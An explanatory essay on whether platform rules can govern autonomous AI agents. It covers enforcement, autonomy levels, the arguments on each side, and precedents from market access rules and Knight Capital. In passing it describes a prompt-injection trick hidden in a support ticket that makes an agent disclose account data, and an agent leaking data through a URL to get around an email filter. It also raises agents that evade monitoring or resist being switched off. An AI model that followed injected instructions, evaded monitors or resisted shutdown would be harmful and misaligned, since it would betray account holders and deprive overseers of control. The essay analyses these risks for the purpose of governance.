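# Whether platform rules can keep pace with autonomous AI agents

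## How platforms govern by rules, and what an AI agent changes

An online platform is a service that people use under an operator's rules, such as a shop, a social network, a code host or a bank's site. Most operators publish rules, look for violations, and respond by removing posts, blocking access or suspending accounts. This rule-based platform governance developed around human users and the fairly simple programs that some of them wrote. AI agents are systems built on an AI model that use tools such as a browser, an account or a payment card to carry out tasks in many steps. Most of the well-known ones date from 2024 and 2025. An agent can post, buy and run code with little supervision. People who study platforms disagree about whether rule-based governance still works on agents, and their answers depend on the details of how platforms enforce rules and what an agent does on a website.

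### Enforcement in six steps

To enforce a rule, an operator publishes it, detects a violation, identifies who is responsible, decides what to do, imposes a sanction and hears an appeal. For example, a new account on a bicycle repair forum might post forty links to the same tyre shop overnight.

The operator's published rules forbid spam, but the definition of spam varies between platforms. Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues (2022), in *Not all who are bots are evil*, compared the rules of nine platforms and found that Discord and Telegram counted unsolicited messages and invitations as spam, while Twitter also counted identical tweets. Some of the vagueness is deliberate. A Twitter employee told a developer in 2020 that the company would not give exact terms because they would help bad actors work out how to avoid the limits.

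The next step is detection. The forum's software flags the account because it is an hour old and every post carries the same link, or another member reports it. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, Reddit uses language models to look for suspicious activity from the moment someone creates an account, and it makes some suspect accounts verify that a human is behind them.

Attribution means establishing who is responsible. The forum has a username, an email address and an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), none of which proves much. Banning an IP address can also block strangers who share it. Marketplaces in the EU know far more about their sellers because Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires all but small marketplaces to obtain a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before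 the trader may sell to consumers.

A moderator then decides how to respond. The account may belong to an over-keen shop owner who will stop when told to, or it may be one of a group of three hundred. Discourse, which makes forum software, says that moderators on its own support forum review flagged posts and can apply the usual sanctions: removing content, issuing a warning, suspending the account for a time or banning it for good. On other platforms, a person may not be involved at all. Of the nine platforms that Makhortykh and colleagues studied, only Telegram and Wikipedia stated that human moderators assign sanctions.

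Last, the account holder can appeal. Discourse reviews appeals within seven days, and if the user wins, it restores the content and lifts the penalty. In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act generally entitles a sanctioned user to a statement of reasons that includes the facts behind the decision, and Article 20 requires platforms to run a complaint system for removals and suspensions. The procedure may therefore take a week or more, compared with the one night the spammer needs, and it works as a deterrent only if somebody minds losing the account.

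### The tools operators use

The legal foundation is the terms of service, the contract that a user accepts when opening an account. A site can also address automated visitors who have no account, through a file named robots.txt. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out the current standard for this method, which Koster devised in 1994. The operator names a crawler (a program that follows links and collects pages) and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. A line reading "user-agent: ExampleBot" followed by "disallow: /foo" is a request to ExampleBot to stay out of every address that begins with /foo. The standard states that these rules "are not a form of access authorization."

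The scheme also relies on crawlers identifying themselves accurately. Browsers and bots send a label called the user agent string with each request to identify their software, but a bot's developer can set this label to anything, including one used by an ordinary browser.

Other tools do not depend on voluntary compliance. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor may make in a given time. Makhortykh and colleagues found that Discord set separate limits for bots, and that Slack appeared to treat a high request rate as a sign of misuse. Many platforms also run an API (application programming interface), which is an access point for programs rather than people. A developer typically registers and receives an API key, a secret string sent with each request,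 so that the operator can tell whose program is making the request and block it. Operators can similarly suspend the account of anyone who has logged in. But API keys don't help with programs that use the ordinary web pages through a browser, because those programs don't need a key.

Platforms were writing rules for simple bots long before anyone worried about AI agents. In the documents that Makhortykh and colleagues read in 2020 and 2021, Telegram and Wikipedia required bot accounts to carry the word "bot" in their names, and Telegram, WhatsApp and Viber forbade bots to start a conversation with a human. Seven of the nine platforms held the developer responsible for whatever the bot did. (The study covers what platforms wrote down, which is not always what they enforced, and it found some mismatches between the two.)

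### How an agent works

Holding the developer responsible makes sense when the developer wrote the script that the bot follows, but an AI agent has no such script. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. In practice, an agent consists of a model, a set of tools, a loop that connects them, and some form of memory.

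Suppose a user asks an agent for a bicycle chain under 30 euros. The agent's program sends the model this request and a list of tools for opening pages, clicking, typing and running code. The model returns text specifying one tool and how to use it, such as a search on a particular shop's site. The program carries out the search, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model, which produces the next step. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program pauses for the user's input. The record is the agent's short-term memory, and many agents also save notes to files for later sessions.

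The agent reaches the shop as a visitor using its pages. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes early products such as OpenAI's Operator as typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. Nobody chose the clicks in advance. The principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) and the agent vendor (the company that makes or hosts it) may not know which pages the agent opened until afterwards, if they look at all.

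An AI agent's faults can be hard to trace to any single act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it lost money because it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the original failure built up over weeks of decisions rather than coming from a single wrong output. A forum moderator who judges posts one at a time would struggle to catch that kind of failure.

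### Five levels of autonomy

The user's involvement in this varies widely. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user, and treat it as the developer's choice, separate from capability. So a very capable agent may have to ask before every action, and an agent that can only use a calculator may run unattended all day. To show the difference, they take one request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) through five levels of autonomy, keeping the model and tools the same.

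| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work; the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work between them; the user can take over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and feedback; the user can pause it and request changes |
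| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles and consequential steps, such as a login |
| L5 | Observer | The agent finishes the report alone; the user can read its log and has an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces scales like this back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It also adopts the five levels above, with stricter controls for the higher ones.

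*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rates 30 prominent products on the same levels, using public documents and demonstrations rather than tests. Chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT are mostly rated L1 to L3. ChatGPT Agent, which can act on websites, ranges from L2 to L4 and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. Comet, Perplexity's browser, is rated L4 to L5 and works on its own once the user has typed a request. Business agents that a company configures in tools such as Microsoft Copilot Studio often run at L3 to L5 after deployment, when an incoming email or database change can trigger them. The index stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't cover later consumer agents such as Meta's Muse.

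*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which seems to conflict with the claim that L5 products exist. The disagreement looks more like one of definition than of fact. Feng and colleagues describe how a user relates to an agent during a given task, whereas one scale in the survey reserves full autonomy for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. A browser agent can be at L5 for a ten-minute errand and still be far from fully autonomous on that scale.

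Some platform rules depend on these levels. In July 2025, PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents* reported a notice in the code of shops that run on Shopify. The notice ruled out, among other things, any process that "completes payment without a final review step". (A Shopify engineer said that it did not add or remove any rules.) An agent that asks its user before paying seems to comply with the notice, while one that pays without asking does not. But the shop can't tell which kind it is dealing with, because a click on the "buy" button looks the same to its server either way, unless the agent supplies further proof that a person approved.

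### Three kinds of platform

So far the platform has been the site that an agent visits, which is the case most people have in mind. Maruccia's *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots* reports that eBay changed its user agreement, effective 20 February 2026, to bar AI agents from placing orders without human intervention unless eBay has given permission. eBay's robots.txt file already included the line "Checkouts are strictly for human users". That file is only a request, but the agreement is a contract that eBay can invoke against users who accepted it. In either case, eBay can see what a visitor does on its pages but cannot directly see the instructions behind those actions.

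The service that supplies the agent is also a platform, with its own terms and suspensions. UNN's *You can lose access for insulting Claude* (2026) describes an Anthropic usage policy that takes effect on 12 November 2026. The policy covers people who use Claude directly, developers who use it through the API, and customers of other companies' products that include Claude. Anthropic can respond to violations with measures ranging from a warning to termination of access.

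A supplier may be able to see a connection that outsiders can't. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* describes how about 70 websites posed as independent local news outlets and published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic linked them all to one advertising agency in France, removed the agency's Claude account and banned the organisation. But Anthropic doesn't host the websites, so closing the account doesn't take them down.

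Other platforms are built for agents, such as Moltbook, a social network where AI agents do the posting. Staufer and colleagues list Moltbook and the OpenClaw agents among the things that drove attention and concern to new heights in 2026. A CAPTCHA is little use on such a site because programs are allowed there, so the operator has to rely on rules about conduct.

### What it would mean to keep pace

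Four measures make it possible to test whether platform rules keep pace with agents: the harm done before a sanction takes effect, the share of violations the platform catches, the share of legitimate users it wrongly stops, and the cost of handling one case. Rules keep pace if, as activity grows, the first three measures hold steady or improve and the operator can still afford the cost per case.

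An example with invented numbers shows why growth belongs in the definition. Suppose the bicycle forum gets 1,050 new accounts a day, 50 of them spammers. It catches 90% of the spammers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else. Each day it therefore misses 5 spammers, stops 10 legitimate users, and has 55 cases to handle, which cost €110 at €2 each. If all the traffic grows tenfold and the rates stay the same, the forum misses 50 spammers a day, stops 100 legitimate users, and pays €1,100. Its detection is as accurate as before, but a volunteer-run forum may well be unable to pay for it.

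Platforms publish some of the necessary figures, but rarely all of them. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube at one time counted removed videos with and without views. That count bears on harm, because a video that nobody watched before its removal presumably did little damage. Speed also matters, because an account that posts its forty links in a minute leaves moderators less time to act than one that takes all night, even if they catch both in the end.

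The share of violations caught is harder to establish, because an operator doesn't automatically know what it missed. Engadget reports Reddit's own figures of 23 million spam views blocked and roughly 25,000 posts and comments caught per day. Calculating a share would also require an estimate of the spam that got through, for example from checking a random sample of what the filters let pass.

Appeals roughly indicate how many legitimate users a platform wrongly stops. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About one appeal in ten succeeded, and the reversals were less than 0.4% of the bans. The true error rate could be much higher, since many people who lose an account never appeal. The 0.4% figure is also a share of bans rather than of legitimate users, which is the share the measure requires.

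Agents also make it harder to define a legitimate user. If a site permits agents and its filter blocks one that is buying a bicycle chain for its owner, the filter has wrongly stopped the owner. On eBay, where the agent had no permission, the same block would have caught a violation.

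## The case that rule-based control is falling behind

The most pessimistic answer is that these measures will become less effective as agents spread, because agents act faster than violations can be found and punished. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) describes a mismatch "not of values, but of tempo". Inspectors could once keep up with factories and banks because those acted slowly. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) makes the same criticism of manual checks and periodic reviews, and calls for continuous supervision instead.

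Legal scholars reach a similar view for different reasons. The law has long used incentives, monitoring and penalties to control people who act on someone else's behalf. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that these tools have no simple equivalent for AI agents because the tools developed around human beings. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, which they treat as a problem of "regulatory fit" rather than scope.

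None of these sources is mainly about the rules of shops or social networks, but their arguments carry over because a platform enforces its rules in much the same way as a regulator or an employer. The five arguments rest mostly on how agents work, and few measurements support them. They differ a good deal in strength.

### Agents act faster than people can review

The number of violations an account commits before a platform sanctions it depends on how fast the account acts and how long the sanction takes. If every action breaks a rule, for example, that number is the action rate multiplied by the delay.

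| Actions per hour | Delay before the sanction | Violations before the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 hours | 96 |
| 600 | 24 hours | 14,400 |
| 600 | 1 hour | 600 |
| 600 | 9.6 minutes | 96 |

A busy person might take four actions an hour, while an agent that acts every six seconds takes 600. If every action breaks a rule and the platform takes 24 hours to suspend an account, the person commits 96 violations. To hold the agent to the same number, the platform would have to suspend it within 9.6 minutes, because it acts 150 times as fast.

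Rohde finds support in cybernetics, the study of control systems, where Norbert Wiener's work established that feedback controls a system only if the response comes in time. (He also cites W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. That law is usually stated in terms of how many different situations a regulator can answer, so it seems to me a better fit for the range of an agent's actions than for its speed.)

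Simple scripts could post 600 times an hour long before AI agents existed, and they could probably go faster than agents, which have to wait for a model before each step. Platforms responded with rate limits, which reduce the number of actions possible in a given period. But agents can do more at high speed than scripts could. A script could send one message to several hundred sellers, whereas an agent can haggle with each of them.

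Speed also matters more when nobody can undo the action. A moderator may be able to delete 14,400 posts at once, but 14,400 payments are harder to recall. Gardhouse and colleagues raise this problem for two standard emergency tools. A kill-switch shuts a system down when a certain event occurs, so somebody has to specify the event in advance. A rollback returns the system to an earlier safe state, and there may be no such state once an agent has done something irreversible.

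### There are too many actions to review

People can decide only so many cases a day. If a platform handles 100 million actions a day and its filters flag 0.5% of them (again, invented numbers), it has 500,000 cases to review. At 3 minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or one eight-hour day for 3,125 reviewers working without a break. A small operator can't pay for review on anything like that scale and may close, as the link-sharing site Digg did amid a bot problem.

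Users who supervise their own agents have the same difficulty. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, too many to approve individually, and people who face constant permission requests start to approve them by reflex. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) similarly worry that company reviewers may get more context than they have time to read. This weakens rules on human involvement in purchases, such as eBay's and Shopify's, because the human may approve a purchase without reviewing it.

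The figure of 3,125 reviewers depends on people deciding every flagged case, and many platforms leave much of that work to software. If software settles 99% of the cases, 5,000 remain, enough for about 31 reviewers. But if the software wrongly punishes a user in 1% of its 495,000 decisions and all of those users appeal, another 4,950 cases need human review, and the platform needs about twice as many reviewers.

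Some platforms evidently don't hire human reviewers. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media posts about harm from AI, lists complaints about automated bans without a clear justification or any human review. Users lost purchases, conversation histories and access they needed for work. These complaints show the kind of damage a platform risks when it cuts its cost per case, though they can't provide an error rate.

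Volume is a strong argument against manual review, as it was in the days of email spam. Agents probably increase the volume, since people who could never have written a script can now automate what they do online.

### Nobody can list everything an agent might do

A rule that forbids particular actions covers only the actions it lists. A complete list is possible in principle for a bot that follows a script, but not for an agent. Kaptein and colleagues report tasks that took from a handful of steps to thousands, and two runs of the same agent on the same task may differ. An agent with ten tools, ten ways to use each and five steps to take can choose among 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences. Mavračić, a company founder, argues in the opinion piece *Governing AI that actually listens* that most such paths are impossible to map in advance.

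The principal often can't supply the list either. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or how to find customers, so the agent has to decide.

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, describes how a list of rules can go wrong. An agent can send emails, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent fetches sensitive data, writes it into a web address and opens the address. The data leaves through the browser, which the filter doesn't cover. The filter also checks for credit card numbers, which this agent cannot obtain.

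McCann, of the company Mashin, thinks such gaps are mathematically unavoidable as long as the rules are about a program's behaviour. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Complying with the policy is a property that some programs have and others don't, so the theorem applies to it.

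The theorem is correct, but its relevance to platforms is limited. It applies to ordinary scripts as much as to agents, and a platform normally checks requests as they arrive rather than trying to predict everything a visitor's program will ever do. McCann's own remedy works in much the same way. The program declares each action before it happens, and a checkpoint decides only whether that action has the necessary permission, which an algorithm can do.

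Besides, many platform rules don't list actions at all. A ban on fraud covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with Microsoft funding, gives an example of how far a rule about outcomes can reach. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, saying that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

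However, broad rules are slower to apply than a checklist and add to the review load, because somebody must judge whether an unfamiliar case falls under them. Platforms already do this for human users, whose behaviour can't be listed in advance either. Moderators had time to review the inventive things people did, and filters could catch bots, which were fast but repetitive. Agents are harder to police because they have some of a person's range and can work at a program's speed.

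### Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result

Some violations only become visible when several actions are considered together. In Kaptein and colleagues' simplest example, an agent reads a database and then emails someone outside the company, which together may amount to leaking data. Permission settings don't help, because the agent is allowed to do both. Judging one step at a time also misses the problem, as with Claude's vending machine.

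A harder example involves two agents at a financial firm, one that advises clients and one that trades. The firm has to keep information about pending deals away from its traders. The advisory agent reads about a deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's answer may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule on its own, so only someone who can see both agents' records will find the problem.

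An agent's steps on a platform look innocent because the account holder is entitled to take them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) contrasts agents with search engines and approved API clients, which usually stay outside a user's account. An agent works inside the account, where it can read, compare, fill in forms and draft messages with the user's permission.

This argument also predates AI. Bank customers have split large cash deposits into small ones to avoid a report, and banks and legislators responded with rules against splitting. In a new version, someone can file a support ticket that contains instructions for the agent that will read it, a trick called prompt injection. The agent opens the ticket, follows the instructions and discloses account data. Opening tickets and answering queries are both part of its job, and a scripted bot would have ignored the instructions.

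Kaptein and colleagues propose a different kind of rule, a function that returns the probability of a violation based on which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and the state of the organisation. Such a rule can therefore allow an ordinary email but block the same email if the agent has already read restricted data.

The proposal is conceptual, without experiments, and it requires a view of the whole sequence of actions. A company can log what its own agents do, but a shop sees only what happens in the shop, so it can't connect an order with something the agent read in its owner's inbox a minute earlier. I think this limited view is a more serious obstacle for platforms than the difficulty of writing the rule.

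### Suspensions deter people, not software

A suspension deters only those who mind it, and an agent may not. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money", and doubts that losing reputation or freedom would deter an AI agent any better. Threats are also the wrong remedy for incompetence, because an agent that gives customers false information about a company's policies may have no bad motive to discourage.

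Developers could try to build agents that fear penalties, but Kolt expects this to cause problems. An agent that valued its own money would have interests that conflict with its principal's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

Suspending an account also achieves little if the software comes straight back. If the agent that the platform suspends after 9.6 minutes needs two minutes to open a new account and resume, it gets through about 124 accounts a day. At 96 violations per account, that makes roughly 11,900 violations, not much better than the 14,400 on a platform that took 24 hours to react. Faster enforcement therefore does little good where new accounts are free and easy to open, though it does more on a marketplace that has to identify its sellers.

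*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls this kind of evasion "escape through proliferation". It suggests, among other measures, letting a sanctioned operator create new agents only on probation. Any such scheme requires knowing which agents belong to whom. Arbel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that anyone who can't tell agents apart may blame one person for what another person's agent did.

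Still, suspending a conventional bot could only ever deter the people behind it. Most of the platforms in Makhortykh and colleagues' study held the bot's developer responsible, and the developer might well care about a suspension. A platform can likewise penalize an agent's principal or vendor if it can find them, though an agent that runs on its user's own machine may leave the platform with no hosting company to contact. Kolt cites legal scholars who think that the producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage.

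Unlike someone who wrote a spam script and knew what it would do, an agent's owner may first learn of a violation from the suspension notice. The penalty can teach that owner to supervise more closely, but it can't deter a decision the owner never made. A warning might also reach the agent itself, as text in its model's input. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents then comply, since theories of deterrence can't answer that.

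### Whether the rules fail or only the review

The speed and volume of agents' activity are reasons to doubt human review. These objections would be much weaker if software made the decisions, and they are no reason to think that a ban on spam or fraud is the wrong rule. Even the argument from deterrence is about the penalty rather than the rule. Critics who conclude that "rules don't work on agents" because "people can't check all this" therefore need a further argument.

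Reed and colleagues examined the UK's regulation of content platforms, along with data protection, financial services and the EU's AI Act. They expect after-the-fact oversight to become ineffective for managing risk, but they regard required outcomes, guidelines and governance duties as "still appropriate tools", provided that oversight is done in real time, almost certainly by AI systems. Rohde likewise calls static rulemaking "necessary but insufficient". Mavračić wants each agent to carry its rules with it and check them at the moment of decision.

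The wording of some rules no longer fits. The UK's Online Safety Act covers content that a user generates on a service, uploads to it or shares there. Reed and colleagues imagine a case in which a company tells an agent to promote its business, and the agent then prompts the platform's own AI to produce the posts. It is unclear whether a user generated that content. Closing a gap in an Act may require new legislation, but a platform can amend its own terms, as eBay did.

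The case against automated review is harder to answer. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but potentially dangerous, because they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor. However, developers can design agents to keep detailed records of everything they do, which most employees don't do. Reed and colleagues add that some agents may learn during training to evade monitoring. They also describe a perverse incentive for organisations to avoid close monitoring, because it produces evidence of what they knew.

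Almeida and colleagues object to relying on algorithms to control algorithms. If nothing else can control them, they argue, people have less and less room to decide anything. They want humans to set and record each agent's objectives and to remain in charge of auditing. Auditors wouldn't have to review every decision. On the invented platform above, a random 1% sample of the software's 495,000 daily decisions would be 4,950 cases, which would require about 31 more reviewers.

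## The case that platforms can keep up

The optimistic case starts from the fact that an agent works on other people's property. However fast or unpredictable it is, the operator of a shop or a forum can refuse it, slow it down or charge it. Versions of this view are common among platform operators and among people who work in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on platforms. Paul Rockwell, who has worked in that field at LinkedIn and Pinterest, thinks platforms have been asking the wrong question. Stevenson, in *It's Not a Replay Attack. It's a Reasoning Attack*, reports his view that automation alone is no longer the thing to look for. Arkose Labs' *Titan Talks with Paul Rockwell* describes a move from "detect and block" to working out what an agent intends and who authorised it. (Arkose Labs sells protection against bots, so it benefits if platforms believe that better tools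 will solve the problem.)

Reddit has begun to make a similar distinction. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), accounts that use automation now carry an "App" label, and developers can register their programs to get one. Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day. It also checks whether some suspect accounts are run by a human, and its CEO, Steve Huffman, wants to do this without learning who the person is.

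### Platforms control what an agent needs

To buy a bicycle chain, an agent needs an account at the shop, a payment card, a computer to run on and usually access to some company's model. Any company that supplies one of these can cut the agent off. This is a good reply to the objection that nobody can list everything an agent might do, because every purchase goes through the shop's checkout, where the shop can set conditions without knowing what the agent did before.

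The law mostly seems to favour the platform. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) finds that existing contracts, laws and practices give platforms, and the cloud security companies that protect them, "practically unlimited discretion" to block agents. This finding carries more weight because the paper argues for limiting that discretion. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) also raises concerns about platforms as gatekeepers, but accepts that a user's permission doesn't give an agent an unrestricted right to enter.

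*Delegation Rights* cites long-standing research on platforms as private governors that set technical and contractual rules for how developers and merchants may take part. But an agent that works inside its user's account is harder to exclude than a merchant, because the platform has to either tell the agent apart from the user or shut out both.

An agent that uses a real person's account can't easily come back after a suspension. A shopping agent, for example, needs its owner's account and card. The account may hold years of orders, so the owner has a good reason to keep the agent out of trouble. Controlling access is therefore most useful to a bank or marketplace that checks identities, and least useful to a forum that lets anyone post under a new name. Even a powerful shop may hesitate to block agents, since doing so can mean turning away paying customers.

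### Software can review what software does

Platforms can use AI to review agents' actions when people can't do it quickly enough. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* contrasts human teams, which need weeks of retraining when a policy changes, with AI evaluators that can review material at scale. This is a consultancy's description of where the industry is going, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

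A platform has some advantages over the people who attack it. It can see all its accounts at once, so it may notice that three hundred of them are promoting the same tyre shop even if no single post looks suspicious. It can also hold a new account's posts for a few minutes while it checks them.

The cost of catching a violation depends on how rare violations are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent calls its model ten times to write and post one spam comment, and that one comment in a hundred is spam. The platform has to check a hundred comments to catch that one. It spends no more than the spammer if a check costs a tenth as much as a call, and a small model that only sorts comments may well be that cheap. If only one comment in ten thousand is spam, a check would have to cost a thousandth as much as a call.

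Accuracy is harder to predict. ROOST makes safety tools and favours using AI for this work, yet its *How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety* concedes that abuse and fraud are getting harder to detect. Safety teams use hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of new material with those of known bad material. This works on copies, but AI can make every piece of spam different. Agents can also open accounts from real browsers on common types of machine, so the accounts look ordinary. Automated review could solve the staffing problem and still miss a growing share of violations.

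### A few companies supply most of the agents

A platform may only have to persuade a handful of companies to make agents follow a new rule, whereas with human users it has to get millions of individuals to comply. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products in their index rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They also classed 23 of the 30 as fully closed, so users can't rewrite the software. If eBay wanted agents to stop before the checkout, a vendor that agreed could change its agent's behavior for every customer with one update.

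Vendors can also act where a platform has no power, as Anthropic did when it removed the Claude account of the French agency behind the fake local news sites.

However, the index probably makes the market for agents that cause trouble look more concentrated than it is. It covers general-purpose products that attract wide public interest or come from prominent developers, such as companies worth at least $1 billion. A small, specialised tool that the index leaves out would be enough for a spammer. Seven of the 30 products have an open-source framework, and nine let users choose between model providers, so a user refused by one company may go to another.

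The companies don't always answer, either. When Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, only 23% responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments. A large platform has more leverage than a group of academics because it can threaten to block the agent, but a small forum probably doesn't. Staufer and colleagues also point out that relying on so few models creates single points of failure. If an update made one model family less safe, a platform might see the same violation from thousands of unrelated accounts at once.

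### Breaking the rules only has to stop paying

Platforms don't need to catch every violation. A spammer motivated by money will give up once a new account costs more than it earns before the platform suspends it. If each violation earned two cents, the agent that breaks a rule 600 times an hour would make $12 an hour, so an account that cost more than $12 would lose money if the platform suspended it within an hour.

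| Delay before suspension | Violations | Earnings per account |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 14,400 | €288.00 |
| 1 hour | 600 | €12.00 |
| 9.6 minutes | 96 | €1.92 |

If a new account costs €3, perhaps because it requires a fresh phone number, the spammer makes money on the two slower platforms but loses €1.08 per account on the fastest one. Even a small entry cost can make spam unprofitable if the platform suspends accounts quickly. A platform that takes a day to react would have to charge more than €288 per account, which no ordinary user would pay.

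Honest users pay the entry fee too, and someone with a single question about a puncture may not pay €3 to ask it. A refundable deposit would mainly cost violators, although users suspended by mistake would also lose it. Platforms could also charge for the suspicious behaviour itself. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) suggests that, subject to further tests, trading venues could consider fees that rise with the share of orders a trader cancels, because some traders place orders only to create a false impression of activity.

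This approach doesn't work on everyone. A thief who gets €500 from one fraudulent payment can afford 166 new accounts at €3 each. People who harass others for the sake of it, or spread propaganda on a government's budget, aren't trying to make a profit. It also doesn't prevent accidental violations, since the agent's owner wasn't trying to make money from them.

### How brokers check orders before they reach the market

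Stock markets are the main precedent for governing fast software with written rules, and they have had to deal with both profiteers and accidents. Most investors can't send orders directly to a US exchange, so they go through a broker, which has its own identifier there. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. In some cases there were no checks at all, which was known as "naked" access.

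In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, gave an example of the danger. Trading programs could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a faulty program placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

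The SEC therefore adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before sending them. A broker's systems must be reasonably designed to stop an order if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size looks like a mistake, or it seems to duplicate another order;
- the customer may not trade that security, or the order breaks another rule that applies before entry.

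The broker must control these checks itself, though a narrow exception lets it share some of them with another registered broker. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The broker is also legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whoever sent the order.

The broker can do all this without understanding how the trading program arrived at an order, because the broker's software only compares each order with a few numbers. One of them is a running total of what the customer has already committed, which lets the software also catch harm that builds up from orders that are each allowed.

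### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012 shows what can happen without such checks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the counter that told this function when an order was complete. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When orders with that switch arrived, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending orders without a counter to stop it.

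While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, involving over 397 million shares. It ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and a short position (a bet that prices will fall) of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million. The failure also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

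People at Knight had several chances to stop it. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limit and couldn't block orders. Finally, Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, and those servers began to run the old code too. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, so an automatic stop at that limit should have prevented almost all of the loss.

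The case is also awkward for the optimists, because the rule had been in force for about a year and Knight's own compliance review had concluded that the firm satisfied it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying most of the findings, in what the SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was 38 times as large, and even the prospect of losing that much hadn't led Knight to install the checks, because it hadn't considered that the program might fail in this way.

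### Pausing the market

Exchanges also have a safeguard, called limit up-limit down (LULD), that applies to everyone trading a given stock. They proposed it after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. A stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. In an example from the LULD Plan, a large company's shares closed at $25 and may trade between $23.75 and $26.25, 5% either side. If the lowest price any seller is asking drops to $23.75, trading in the stock stops for five minutes unless buyers accept all the offers at that price, or sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds. The same rule applies if the highest bid reaches the upper limit.

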